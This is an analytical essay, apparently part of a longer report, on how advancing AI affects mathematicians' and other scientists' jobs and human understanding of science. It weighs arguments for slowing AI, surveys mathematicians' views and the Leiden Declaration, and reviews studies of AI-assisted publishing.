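In most sciences, people also have to build instruments, run experiments and collect samples. At the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a meeting of prize-winning mathematicians and computer scientists with younger researchers, physicists were much less worried about AI than mathematicians were. According to Musser's *When AI Can Do It All, What Will Be Left*, their reason was that the main bottleneck in physics is the time, energy and money that experiments require. Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist, pointed out that some experiments take 10 to 20 years to plan and carry out. AI can help decide which data from a particle collider to keep, but it cannot make the collider cheaper to build.

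AI may even raise demand for some scientists. If it proposes more promising drugs than laboratories can test, people who know how to test them become more valuable, at least until robots can do the testing. Researchers who mainly analyse data or run simulations are less protected. The risk probably depends on a scientist's tasks rather than their discipline, since theoretical physicists work much as mathematicians do.

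### What mathematicians expect

In July 2026, a writer for Timothy B. Lee's site Understanding AI talked to more than 20 mathematicians at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. The resulting article, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, reports a wide range of views. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, is confident that AI will "very shortly" become far better than people at what professional mathematicians currently do, and he doubts that the profession will survive in its present form. He also announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety.

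Yu Deng, who received the same medal, expects AI to help mathematicians rather than replace them. People would invent theories and frameworks, and AI would work out the technical details. As AI improved, people would count more of the work as technical detail. Many of the others held similar views, and a fair number had found AI useful in their own research. One graduate student uses it to fill gaps in proofs, but first decides what the project is about and which methods to try.

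History gives some support to Deng's view. When computers took over many calculations that mathematicians had done by hand, mathematicians moved on to harder problems. But this pattern will continue only as long as people can solve some harder problems better than AI does. Tsimerman notes that people used to say AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would manage competition problems but never research. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thinks the evidence so far is consistent with AI's ability to invent theories either reaching a ceiling or continuing to improve.

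Schneier and his co-author think the profession is safe in the short term. They divide AI's results into counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove and new applications of known techniques. They have not yet seen AI build a substantial new theory to solve a problem, as experienced mathematicians sometimes do. But they expect AI to learn to do this "sooner rather than later", so their argument applies to the next few years at most.

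The argument seems too reassuring even for those years, because it applies more to leading mathematicians than to the profession as a whole. Most mathematicians do not build major new theories. Gowers points out that a lot of good human mathematics consists of combining existing knowledge and techniques, which Schneier and his co-author say AI does well.

Doctoral students may be the most exposed. In May, Gowers gave some research questions to GPT-5.5 Pro, a model that anyone could pay to use. In under two hours it found a result that he thought would make a reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis, although the result relied heavily on a student's earlier ideas. Supervisors often start new students on fairly easy problems, and Gowers thinks this will no longer work if AI can solve them. Haggstrom's best guess that month, in *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, was that within 6 to 12 months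 any doctoral student in mathematics would be able to write a perfectly good thesis, by past standards, in a week.

If he is right, a university could keep every doctoral post and still have trouble training mathematicians. It would also struggle to choose among applicants for later posts, because a thesis would be weak evidence of its author's ability. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Understanding AI that early-career mathematicians are generally more anxious than established ones, which seems reasonable.

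Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto described the worst case to about 40 mathematicians who met at OpenAI's offices in August. In that scenario, AI would produce so much advanced research that there would be little incentive to keep human experts, and human expertise in mathematics would be lost. Litt considers this unlikely, but wants mathematicians to start adapting now.

### Who pays scientists

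Whether scientists keep their jobs depends on what their employers are paying for. A company employs researchers mainly for results it can use, and has little reason to keep them if AI can produce equally good results for less. Research grants often pay doctoral students and postdocs to work on a particular project, and a funder might spend some of that money on computing instead. Universities pay most of their permanent staff to teach as well as to do research.

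Teaching may protect mathematicians' jobs more than those of other scientists. Mathematics departments teach large numbers of engineers, economists and biologists, and in the United States many doctoral students in mathematics earn their stipends by teaching. Biomedical laboratories depend more on research grants. So although AI can do more of a mathematician's research than of a biologist's, a mathematician's salary may depend less on research.

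Teaching would protect only some academic jobs. Suppose a department employs 40 people who spend half their time teaching. If AI did all the research and the university stopped paying for it, 20 people could do the same amount of teaching, and the other 20 posts would last only if someone wanted to pay people to do mathematics for another reason. This calculation also assumes that the university needs as much human teaching as before. Häggström thinks AI may change undergraduate education as radically as research.

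At the Heidelberg forum, the mathematician Maia Fraser warned that society's willingness to support mathematics research is already tenuous and might not survive automation.

### What employment figures could show

There is little good evidence on whether scientists are losing jobs to AI. Neither The Washington Post nor Understanding AI describes a mathematician who has lost one. Cranmer said in Heidelberg that physics was "not yet seeing the job displacement", and that AI had brought new investment into his field. This is one physicist's impression from before the results of 2026.

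Even perfect hiring figures for 2026 would not be enough to show whether AI is taking work from scientists, because universities usually fill posts months in advance. Most people who started a doctorate or a faculty job in autumn 2026 will have received their offers before OpenAI announced the unit distance result in May. That result could first affect hiring for posts starting in autumn 2027.

If the number of jobs for scientists does fall, there will be possible causes other than AI. In early 2025, several American universities admitted fewer doctoral students because they expected to lose federal research money. AI can hardly have been the reason, since it was then far from solving well-known open problems. A graph showing only falling admissions and improving AI would mislead readers into thinking that AI caused the fall.

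Comparing fields and countries would help to separate the two causes. If AI is mainly responsible, the number of jobs should fall early in mathematics and theoretical computer science, even in countries with stable research budgets. If budget cuts are mainly responsible, losses should be concentrated in countries that have made cuts and in fields that depend on grants, such as biomedicine. Employment figures for industrial researchers would also help, since companies can adjust their staff faster than universities and have less reason to keep people whose work AI can do.

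A count of academic posts would miss Alon's own case, and it could also be misleading. Tsimerman chose to leave academia for OpenAI, and Alon observes that other first-rate mathematicians have moved to AI companies, partly for the pay and partly because "maybe this is where the action now is". If their universities do not replace them, the number of academic mathematicians will fall even though none of them lost a job to AI.

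AI and budget cuts may not be separate causes of lost research jobs. Understanding AI mentions a recent White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. A government could cut research posts because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that AI can replace the people in them, or it could use AI to justify cuts it already wanted to make. Slowing AI development might not save these posts, because officials could still point to what AI has already done.

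## Would keeping scientists in work justify slowing AI?

Keeping scientists in work is probably too weak a reason on its own to slow AI. Scientists could lose a great deal, and much of it is not money. But a government could keep paying them while AI advanced, so a slowdown would have to be justified by what a salary cannot preserve, mainly the chance to discover things that nobody knew and that somebody needs. Slowing AI to preserve that chance would make everyone who needs the results wait longer. The argument comes closest to succeeding in pure mathematics, where few people are waiting.

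### What scientists would lose

No campaign has argued for slowing AI to keep scientists in work, so the strongest version of the argument has to start with what scientists say they would lose. Mathematicians have written the most about this, because AI affected their work first.

Scientists often have bigger worries about AI than losing income. Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, writes that some mathematicians fear for their jobs, but that those he talks to seem more worried about how AI will change the experience of doing mathematics. Most of them took up the subject because they enjoy thinking, and for others it is closer to a calling. Hampshire, in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, reports "a profound spiritual crisis" after AI systems found counterexamples to several long-standing conjectures in about a week.

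Mathematicians also value their connection with other mathematicians, past and present. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker quotes his colleague Josephine Yu, who feels that doing research puts her in conversation with many people who came before her. She fears that machines talking to machines will now dominate that conversation.

Discovery may be the hardest of these goods to replace. The philosopher Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, compares today's researchers to Amundsen and Scott, the last great polar explorers to travel without motors. Discoveries are scarce because each can be made only once. If AI makes all the worthwhile ones, people will permanently lose the chance to devote their lives to making them, whereas a lost salary can be replaced.

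Lederman rejects that argument, though he takes it seriously. He thinks a discovery matters because of what it leads to, whether that is the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself or a solved problem. If we learned that an alien had found penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think less of Fleming's life, because he still saved many people.

The example only partly applies to AI. Fleming's patients needed him because the alien had told nobody, whereas AI companies publish their results. If a mathematician proves a theorem a week after an AI system has posted the proof, nobody still needs the mathematician's proof, and the mathematician may enjoy it less too. So the pessimist is partly right, at least about scientists whose pleasure depends on the result being new.

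Lederman gives more weight to service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs. He agrees that its disappearance would be a real loss, but denies that it would be a loss overall, since many people dislike their jobs and the same change would end much disease and deprivation. He finds it narcissistic to regret that change because it takes away your chance to be a hero.

Lederman compares the grief that remains to grief for the dying dialects of Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his in-laws live. Neighbouring villages there have different words for the same chestnut porridge, but young people no longer speak the dialects. People mourn this loss without wishing that anyone had been forced to stay in the valley. In reply to a reader, Lederman says he wanted to show that many people are hostile to a world where work isn't needed because of personal grief, not because they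 have good reason to believe it would be worse.

His essay could still support a case for slowing AI, though he does not make one. He expects the loss to fall on people already working, whose culture taught them to find their identity in their jobs, and he expects their children to know how to live differently. He also thinks people adjust to such changes far more easily over a lifetime than in five years. If he is right, a slowdown would need to last only until today's scientists had finished their careers, while young people who knew what was coming chose other lives.

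This is probably the best version of the argument, because it explains how delay alone could help. But the delay would have to be very long. A researcher who is 30 now will retire in the 2060s, while the waiting period Amodei proposes would delay AI by a few months, based on Lifland's estimates.

### Mathematicians who resist AI

The mathematicians who resist AI most strongly mainly ask for limits within their own profession. In *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) argues for "total opposition" to using AI in mathematics. He begins with a test that Ronnie Cheng and two co-authors reported in July. Before releasing a finished paper, Cheng gave the problem to an AI system called Danus. The three reported that Danus solved it with an equivalent proof, without having seen Cheng's.

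Jobs are among Weinreich's reasons. He finds it hard to see why anyone should pay a human to prompt a computer, or how mathematicians could ask politicians for money if research could be done without mathematicians. But he says the matter "goes much further than jobs". He thinks people come to understand an argument properly by writing it up, that AI-generated papers will break the journal system, and that AI companies are building something they may fail to control.

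He wants mathematicians to carry out his proposals. Departments would reserve some posts for people who avoid AI and give AI-free papers more weight in tenure decisions. Journals might let anyone who shows that they understand a paper as well as an author would become a co-owner of it, even after publication. Institutions would give grants and prizes for "natural mathematics". He wants mathematicians to use their authority to oppose AI's development, but he proposes no law or treaty to slow it. About 150 mathematicians wrote to him, which led to the founding of the Association for Human Mathematics in September. The association had about 700 members later that month.

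Mathematicians are divided over AI. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts Weinreich's position at one extreme and the wholesale promotion of mathematics made by AI with no human involvement at the other. Many people in between want to use AI openly and responsibly.

A doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, writing as tasmin, asks for more than Weinreich does. In *Mathematicians need to act*, written after OpenAI announced its ten results in August, the student urges mathematicians not to work for AI companies, verify proofs for them or accept their free subscriptions. The student also calls for a campaign to regulate companies that "directly threaten our livelihoods and those of many other people". Such regulation might or might not slow AI.

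In a later post, *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, the scientist tasmin asks mathematicians to observe a moratorium on using language models to prove new theorems, and adds that "we are desperately in need of a global AI pause". The post also defends scientists' livelihoods, but in a separate argument. There, tasmin says that AI companies used scientists' papers to build models that will put some of those scientists out of work, and concludes that mathematicians should organise.

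The call for a pause is part of an ethical argument that trying to build AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task is irresponsible, because success would be disastrous for society. In this argument, the harm to mathematicians follows from the broader claim that more capable AI is bad for everyone.

A moratorium among mathematicians would do little to slow AI by itself. Tasmin thinks mathematicians' labour is critical to improving the models, and a boycott would surely deprive the companies of some expert checking and prestige. But the companies also employ mathematicians, and proof-checking software works without volunteers. The moratorium is better understood as a limit on use, like a university's rule against AI in theses. In the same post, tasmin concedes that people could cheat, that other countries might not comply and that the dissenters are unlikely to succeed.

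Concern about livelihoods extends beyond people who refuse to use AI. In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) name the threat to skilled people's livelihoods as one reason others question AI's rapid development.

### Patients and other users of science

Society pays for science mostly because it benefits people who are not scientists. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* compares the consumers of science, such as patients and users of technology, with its producers. If AI makes good research cheap and plentiful, consumers will benefit in much the same way as cloth buyers did in the Industrial Revolution, when almost everyone became able to afford better clothes. Scientists would be in the position of the artisans who had made cloth by hand.

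Slowing AI would keep scientists in work by leaving the problems they work on unsolved for longer. In medicine, patients would wait longer for treatments so that human researchers could be the ones to find them, and few medical researchers would openly ask for that.

A slowdown also would not help every scientist. Machines took over spinning in the 1760s and ruined the spinners' trade, but cheap yarn made hand-loom weavers prosperous until power looms arrived in the early 1800s. The Transmitter suggests that pure mathematicians may lose their work as the spinners did, while biologists could prosper like the weavers if AI makes new treatments possible and investment follows. Slowing AI might then protect mathematicians but hurt biologists, although it would also delay robots taking over the biologists' experiments.

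Mathematicians can reply that no patients depend on their theorems. The student tasmin reports an analysis by Marcel Goh, a doctoral student at McGill University, in which a doctor could use AI to diagnose twice as many patients a day, and more accurately. Both students think it would be wrong for the doctor to refuse. It is much less clear that a digital artist must use AI to do a week's work in a day. They think mathematicians are usually more like the artist, because most pure mathematics has no direct effect on anyone outside the field.

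This is a good reply for much of pure mathematics, but it doesn't answer the point about medical research. It is also hard to predict which mathematics will be useful. In *Math after AI*, published on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak recalls G. H. Hardy's 1940 remark that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity. Public-key cryptography now depends on number theory, and GPS depends on relativity.

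The reply also raises the question of why taxpayers should pay for theorems that nobody needs. According to tasmin, the public benefits mainly from mathematicians who teach undergraduates, train graduate students and explain the subject. That is a sound reason to employ mathematicians but not to slow AI, because a mathematician can teach calculus just as well after AI has learned to prove theorems. Teaching jobs may not stay safe either. *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) warns that engineering departments will stop needing mathematicians' courses if those courses do not teach engineers to solve problems with AI. It adds that "we are in for a rough time" if enjoyment is the best argument mathematicians have for teaching their subject.

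### Translators and programmers

A literary translator may have spent twenty years learning the craft, love it, and feel in conversation with dead authors. Many programmers enjoy solving hard problems as much as mathematicians do. If the loss of skilled, absorbing work were enough to justify holding back a technology, hand spinners would have been justified in stopping the spinning machine. Aaronson's question about the printing press applies here. A scientist who uses machine translation and AI-written code, but asks for AI to be slowed before it reaches science, owes translators and programmers an explanation.

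The best explanation is probably that science offers discovery, and discoveries can run out. Each theorem can be proved for the first time only once, while people will keep writing books that need translating. It is less obvious that mathematics as a whole can run out. Baker points out that there will always be problems that even the best AI cannot solve, which he connects to a theorem of Gödel's. He also says he could easily come up with harder problems if AI solved the ones in his notebooks. But a problem too hard for the best AI may be far too hard for people, so mathematicians could still run out of problems that they are able to solve and AI has not already solved.

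Even if discovery is a special good, scientists would not necessarily lose more than other workers. A freelance translator without savings may suffer more than a professor who keeps a salary but loses the joy of research. Scientists are also in some ways better placed than most workers. In one of tasmin's examples, a friend in software engineering has to use ChatGPT to keep his job, whereas mathematicians have unusual freedom in how they work. That freedom is worth less to a postdoc on a short contract, who has to compete with colleagues who use AI.

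Scientists also have a complaint about how AI companies used their work. Many published their papers on the understanding that the knowledge would belong to humanity, and companies then trained commercial models on them. But scientists aren't alone in this, because companies also trained models on the work of translators and programmers. The natural remedy is payment, which tasmin lists among the things mathematicians could demand, and paying people for their work doesn't require slowing AI.

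The dissenters answer the charge of special pleading by asking for everyone to be protected, and tasmin says outright that mathematicians are far from the most important victims. This makes the argument fairer, but it also makes it an argument about workers in general, in which scientists count only for their small share of the workforce.

### Paying scientists anyway

Governments could keep scientists in their posts without slowing AI. The way scholars are supported has changed before. Barak recounts that the Medicis supported Galileo, Fermat practised law and Newton worked at the Royal Mint, and that states began paying people for pure research only when royal academies and research universities emerged, from the seventeenth century onwards. The student tasmin wants governments and non-profits to keep employing mathematicians even if AI becomes better at proving theorems, and Weinreich's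 reserved posts would do something similar on a small scale.

Governments may refuse to pay mathematicians' salaries. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) draws the absurd conclusion that if only the production of true theorems matters, society should divide its mathematics budget among people, computer models and planks of wood according to how much truth each can produce. People would still do mathematics then, just as they would still dance if machines danced better, but reaching a professional level might become virtually impossible. This danger is real, but it is a poor argument for slowing AI, because a government that won't pay some mathematicians' salaries is unlikely to restrain a whole industry for their sake.

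A more serious objection is that a salary would not preserve what scientists value. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) quotes a mathematician who doubts that universities would lose all their mathematicians within a year, even if AI became strictly superhuman. This respondent mainly fears that the job will stop being fun once AI can prove everything that people can. Many people suggest that mathematicians could instead work out why AI's proofs are true and explain them to others. The same respondent doesn't expect to enjoy that, and another suspects that the suggestion comes mostly from people who already have tenure.

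Tasmin says doctoral students of the same age overwhelmingly agree that they will leave if working conditions get worse in this way. Lederman thinks the future could be much better overall, but that would give him little consolation. He was trained "to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it", and he sympathises with the Go champion Lee Sedol, who retired after losing a match to a Google AI and spoke of "an entity that cannot be defeated".

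The objection is probably right about many of today's scientists, but it may be wrong about those who take up the work later. Chess is more popular than ever, more than twenty years after a computer beat the world champion. Lederman borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's idea that people find purpose in overcoming unnecessary obstacles, as when they train for a marathon. Jason Polak, a reader of his essay, objects that most people need objectives beyond games. He also thinks the comparison with sport fails, because people watch a high jumper for the jump but want intellectual work for the product.

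*The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) defends a more hopeful view. Its two speakers assume, for the sake of argument, that AI alone can solve any problem people and AI can solve together. One of them argues that society will want human experts even then. If that is right, funded mathematicians would still be doing work somebody needs.

If pure mathematicians' theorems already matter to few outsiders, as the dissenters say, then these mathematicians have long done work that is not needed in the way a doctor's is, and they have mostly enjoyed it. AI would take away their chance of being the first to prove a theorem. This seems a smaller loss than no longer being useful, though it is evidently enough to make people miserable.

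### How much would needed work have to be worth?

Scientists draw a salary under either a slowdown or direct funding. If AI slows, employers keep paying them because they need the work done. If AI advances and the state funds the posts, scientists are paid even though AI could do the work. The salaries cost the same under both policies, but direct funding adds the cost of raising extra taxes to pay researchers whom companies employ now. Direct funding also gives everyone the results of research that AI produces, while a slowdown gives scientists work that is needed.

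Those results may be very cheap. The student tasmin is working on a proof that, by tasmin's own guess, would take a person three to six months to write up. A frontier model would need about $200 of computing to do the same. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, the human version costs $25,000 to $50,000. A funder could pay the researcher as before and buy the AI version too for less than 1% more, not counting the time somebody would spend checking the AI's proof.

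How much would needed work have to be worth for a slowdown to be the better policy? A rough answer requires two more assumptions, neither of them a measurement:

- A researcher would give up $50,000 a year, half of the $100,000 above, to have work that is needed instead of a funded post without it.
- Preventing a death is worth $10 million.

If having work that is needed is worth $50,000 a year per researcher, and saving a life is worth $10 million, then a year of needed work for 200 researchers is worth the same as saving one life. Slowing AI is then worse than funding those researchers directly if the AI that would have replaced them would save one more life a year than they would, or do something else of equal value. For 100,000 researchers, the threshold is 500 more lives a year.

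The first assumption is shakier. Someone in Hampshire's state of mind might put the value of needed work ten times higher, at $500,000 a year, and then AI would have to save one extra life for every 20 researchers. Even that doesn't seem very demanding in medical research, if AI speeds up the work as much as its developers hope. If AI adds little to medicine, it might not meet the threshold, but then medical researchers would probably keep their jobs anyway.

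In pure mathematics, the value of protecting jobs could outweigh the benefits of faster AI development. An AI system that took over the work of 200 number theorists might not save any lives for decades. There might be a decent case for slowing AI if the slowdown affected only pure mathematics. But a frontier model that proves theorems also does many other things, so slowing its development to protect mathematicians' jobs would deprive other users of some benefits.

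Mathematicians can instead limit the use of AI within mathematics, as the dissenters propose, which would do patients almost no harm. But it might not be good for mathematics. The objection tasmin finds strongest is that a ban might reduce human understanding, possibly by an enormous amount, because people would learn a lot from AI's proofs.

### Grief for the profession and fear for everyone

Some mathematicians who grieve for their profession keep that grief separate from their fears about AI in general. Baker mourns a mathematical culture that he thinks AI endangers. He is also angry that companies are racing ahead with technology they themselves call extremely risky. He mentions a safety specialist who left Anthropic on the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement and who put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. But Baker doesn't argue for a slowdown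 for either reason. He thinks the world won't go back, so he asks what mathematicians should protect and how they should adapt.

Barak feels grief and excitement. He doesn't think AI-free mathematics has a future as an academic field, and he wants humans to keep a place in research, partly because he considers curiosity-driven science good in itself. He also writes that mathematicians "are people too", and that they face many greater risks from AI than its effect on their profession, as well as potential benefits. He doesn't argue for slowing AI either.

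Jacob Tsimerman expects AI to overtake professional mathematicians very soon and has changed his career in response. According to Weinreich, he stopped taking graduate students because he did not know how to guarantee them a research career, and he has also voiced concerns that AI might destroy the world. He then went to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Weinreich describes this as academic leave, while mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026) says he decided to leave his professorship. His choice suggests that he finds the wider danger more pressing than the fate of his profession, or at least easier to influence. It doesn't show that he wants AI to slow, since he joined one of the companies advancing it. tasmin takes a harsher view, that AI companies lure mathematicians into their safety departments to solve problems the companies are creating.

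Someone can consistently think that safety justifies a slowdown and scientists' jobs do not, since money can replace a salary but cannot make up for extinction. PauseAI, which does not campaign to save any particular job, holds a fairly similar position.

*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post by an academic, describes conversations about both fears. It says that the doom mathematicians feel is mostly about losing their jobs. A year earlier, the academic had tried to explain to colleagues the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that predicts human extinction from superintelligent AI, and they had stared in disbelief. They still react that way, but now they also ask what they should do, and the academic has no good answer.

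## Is human understanding of science a separate reason to slow AI?

Preserving human understanding of science is a separate reason to slow AI, and a better one than protecting scientists' jobs. Suppose a government pays every mathematician a full salary for life while AI proves the theorems. If young people no longer learn to read the proofs, the country may still end up with a vast mathematical literature that nobody alive understands, which could hurt people who are not mathematicians. However, much of the threat to human understanding comes from how people use AI and reward research, and universities, journals and funders could change both without slowing AI.

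### What the public would lose

Most people already rely on science they don't understand, and they may not mind if nobody else understands it either. A correct weather forecast is just as useful when no meteorologist can say why the model works. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this. They put weather forecasting near one extreme, where people mainly want a practical result, and pure mathematics at the other, where understanding is the goal.

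Most sciences lie somewhere between, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that scientists in these fields who bypass understanding might lose the ability to correct old results, develop new theories or train their successors. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very accurately by adding small circles to the orbits whenever a prediction failed. More accurate predictions would never have led them to put the Sun at the centre. AI could likewise keep a wrong theory in use longer by making its predictions good enough.

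The public has a practical reason to want experts who understand the results, because they can notice when a result is wrong or see a new use for it. Mathematicians often make a stronger claim. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed by enabling people to think more clearly about mathematics, not by meeting a quota of theorems. Appel and Haken caused controversy when they used a massive computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought this was because people wanted to know why the theorem was true, and that it had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. That is a good reason for mathematicians to value understanding, but a taxpayer who will never read the proof could fairly ask for the practical reason as well.

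### How a field empties

Doctoral students learn to do research by solving fairly easy open problems. If AI solves those first, fewer students become experts. AI also adds to the literature, so the remaining experts have more to read and less time to explain it. The subject then becomes harder to enter, and fewer students try. Gowers's thesis-chapter experiment in May suggests that the first step has begun, but the later steps are still predictions.

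Thurston saw something similar happen without AI. Early in his career he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He quickly proved a series of major theorems, and other mathematicians began to leave the field. In a passage quoted by Narayanan and Kapoor, he recalls mathematicians advising each other to stay away from it because he was "cleaning it out". Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. He thought that the subject was not exhausted and that neighbouring areas would have advanced much faster if people had kept working on it.

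Narayanan and Kapoor give two causes. First, newcomers found Thurston's write-ups hard to follow. Second, mathematicians get credit mainly for proving theorems, so once he had proved the most prominent ones, others had little to gain from understanding his work.

The field did not die completely. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) points out that Thurston's 1976 paper, which supposedly ended the field, itself called for further work, and that G. Meigniez has recently returned to Thurston's ideas and found unexpected results. A neglected field can therefore recover, at least while neighbouring fields can supply people to revive it. They could not do so if AI caused people to leave all of mathematics at once.

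That is roughly what Gowers fears most in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*. He imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The papers would survive, but reviving the mathematical tradition would take decades. AI could have a similar but gentler effect if people lost the motivation to spend years becoming experts. He thinks that after a decade or two, almost all of mathematics might resemble the areas that exist only in old papers nobody reads.

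Gowers's timescale of a decade or two is too short for a field to disappear through retirement alone. Suppose a field has 400 experts, spread evenly over careers of 40 years, so that ten retire each year. If nobody new joined, 300 would be left after ten years and 200 after twenty. For the field to disappear in that time, many working mathematicians would also have to leave it. This is possible, since the study of foliations lost its researchers because they moved to other subjects.

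### Problems solved too early

Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, thinks AI has separated goals that mathematicians used to achieve at the same time. Solving a hard problem also used to improve people's understanding and build a community around it. At the mathematicians' congress in July, he warned that we are very close to seeing a proved and verified major result that no human can explain, according to Understanding AI.

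In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao describes a scenario in which nobody understands a proof well enough to give a talk on it and take questions, so other mathematicians cannot use it and the field does not progress. He notes that AI solutions often don't identify the key idea and don't train anyone to do better next time. Better prompting could fix some of this, but many people who use AI to solve a problem stop once they have the solution.

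Solving a problem too early can therefore waste it, because much of a good problem's value lies in what people learn and invent while they are stuck on it. In a passage that the blogger Alec Muffett quotes, Tao takes up a warning by the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin that "indiscriminate automated strip-mining" of open problems may destroy the conditions that produce new techniques and new mathematicians. In a September post quoted by Willison (2026), Tao wrote that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which would seriously damage a subject that has relied on openness for centuries.

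These fears are reasonable, but they assume that people learn less from an AI's solution than they would have from their own. Some of this year's results don't fit that assumption, since mathematicians quickly built on the unit distance and group theory proofs. It is less clear whether such solutions lead to work that is easy enough for students.

### The Leiden Declaration

The best-known collective response is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which grew out of a conference of about 60 people at Leiden University in September 2025. A working group of 16 spent eight months writing it and published it on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. It had 2,616 signatories in June, and over 3,000 by late July, according to Gowers.

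The working group lists five things that mathematicians value and five threats to them. It makes more than five recommendations, and the table matches one or two to each threat.

| What mathematicians value | How AI threatens it | What the working group recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs that give certainty and show why a result is true | Plausible but wrong arguments that reviewers struggle to detect | Human descriptions of an AI proof's central arguments, and formal verification where appropriate |
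| Named authors who take credit and responsibility | Models that use published work without citing it | More effort to credit sources, and no training on authors' work without consent |
| Arguments that anyone can check without proprietary tools | Rewards for using AI, which put people without access at a disadvantage | Public computing, and laboratories independent of industry |
| Evaluation by shared standards | Press releases that come before experts can examine a result | Publication in peer-reviewed venues |
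| Expert communities that understand the subject and choose their own questions | Companies' influence over research, and a possibly permanent loss of understanding | Funding that takes these values into account when academics work with companies |

The group also wants governments to regulate the AI industry, citing military uses, mass surveillance, misinformation and environmental harm. Such regulation might slow AI, but the group does not ask for slower development. It comes closest when it advises mathematicians to consider smaller or non-proprietary tools because preserving their values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results", but this refers to a delay in an individual's research. The group also does not ask anyone to protect mathematicians' jobs, although it says the threats often affect students and people early in their careers the most.

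Gowers attended the conference but did not sign the declaration. He is glad it exists and agrees with most of it, but finds some of it too confident. His main doubt is about credit. If AI solves a problem and software confirms the proof, he thinks perhaps nobody deserves credit. He isn't sure this would be bad, since most stars aren't named after astronomers either. He would give most of the credit to whoever digests an AI's proof and explains it to others, and much less to whoever typed the prompt. He would also welcome a flood of AI-assisted papers bringing down the present journal system, provided something better kept the literature organised.

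Gowers would have preferred AI to develop more slowly, but he sees no practical way to slow it. He also rejects the argument that people should resist AI because it may take much of the fun out of mathematics. He finds it hard to argue that everyone should do mathematics the slow way because a tiny fraction of people enjoy it. His worry about expertise does not depend on whether people enjoy the work.

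### More papers, but perhaps less progress

Understanding is hard to measure. Two large studies instead measure how much scientists publish and how wide a range of topics they study, and their findings on range seem to conflict.

Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in Nature in 2026). They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it found about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not, and received 4.84 times more citations.

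Hao and colleagues measured breadth by representing each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measuring how far samples of papers spread. Samples of AI papers spread 4.63% less than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular result without engaging with one another. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data.

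This is weaker evidence of narrowing than it sounds. The difference in breadth is small, and papers that share a set of methods will probably look somewhat alike anyway. Science as a whole becomes narrower only if AI papers replace more varied work, and they were less than 1% of the total. The researchers also left out mathematics, and most of the AI in the study was much older than today's models. They acknowledge they cannot fully establish that AI caused the differences.

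Their figures on teams may matter more for training. Teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, 31% fewer than the 2.89 in other teams, but had only 11% fewer established scientists. Unless there were enough extra teams to make up for this, fewer people were learning to do research. But the junior scientists who used AI were less likely to leave academia and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

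Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked specifically at the models behind chatbots. They analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They counted scientists as users from their first abstract that looked machine-written, then compared their output with that of similar scientists who had not been flagged. Users' output was 36% higher in a repository covering mathematics, physics and computer science, 53% higher in one for biology and 60% higher in one for the social sciences and humanities.

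More papers do harm only if readers can't easily find the good ones, and the same study found that AI has spoiled one rough guide to quality. Among papers without signs of AI help, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Reviewers therefore have more to read and can infer less from how well somebody writes.

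The results on breadth go against the fear of narrowing. Scientists who used language models were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the papers they cited were slightly newer and less famous. Both studies could be right, because scientists can cite a wider range of work while choosing more similar topics. They may also have cited things they had not read. The study cannot show that AI caused any of this. For example, the detector is more likely to flag at least one paper by someone who writes more of them.

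Narayanan and Kapoor argue that publishing more papers may even slow science down. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they collect, stayed constant or slowed. For example, the share of Nobel-winning discoveries that were less than 20 years old when they won fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. They admit that all such measures have flaws. They argue that scientists have time to read only so many papers, so when there are too many, they stick to the well-known ones and overlook original work. If they are right, using AI to produce more papers won't speed up science, because the limit is how much scientists can read.

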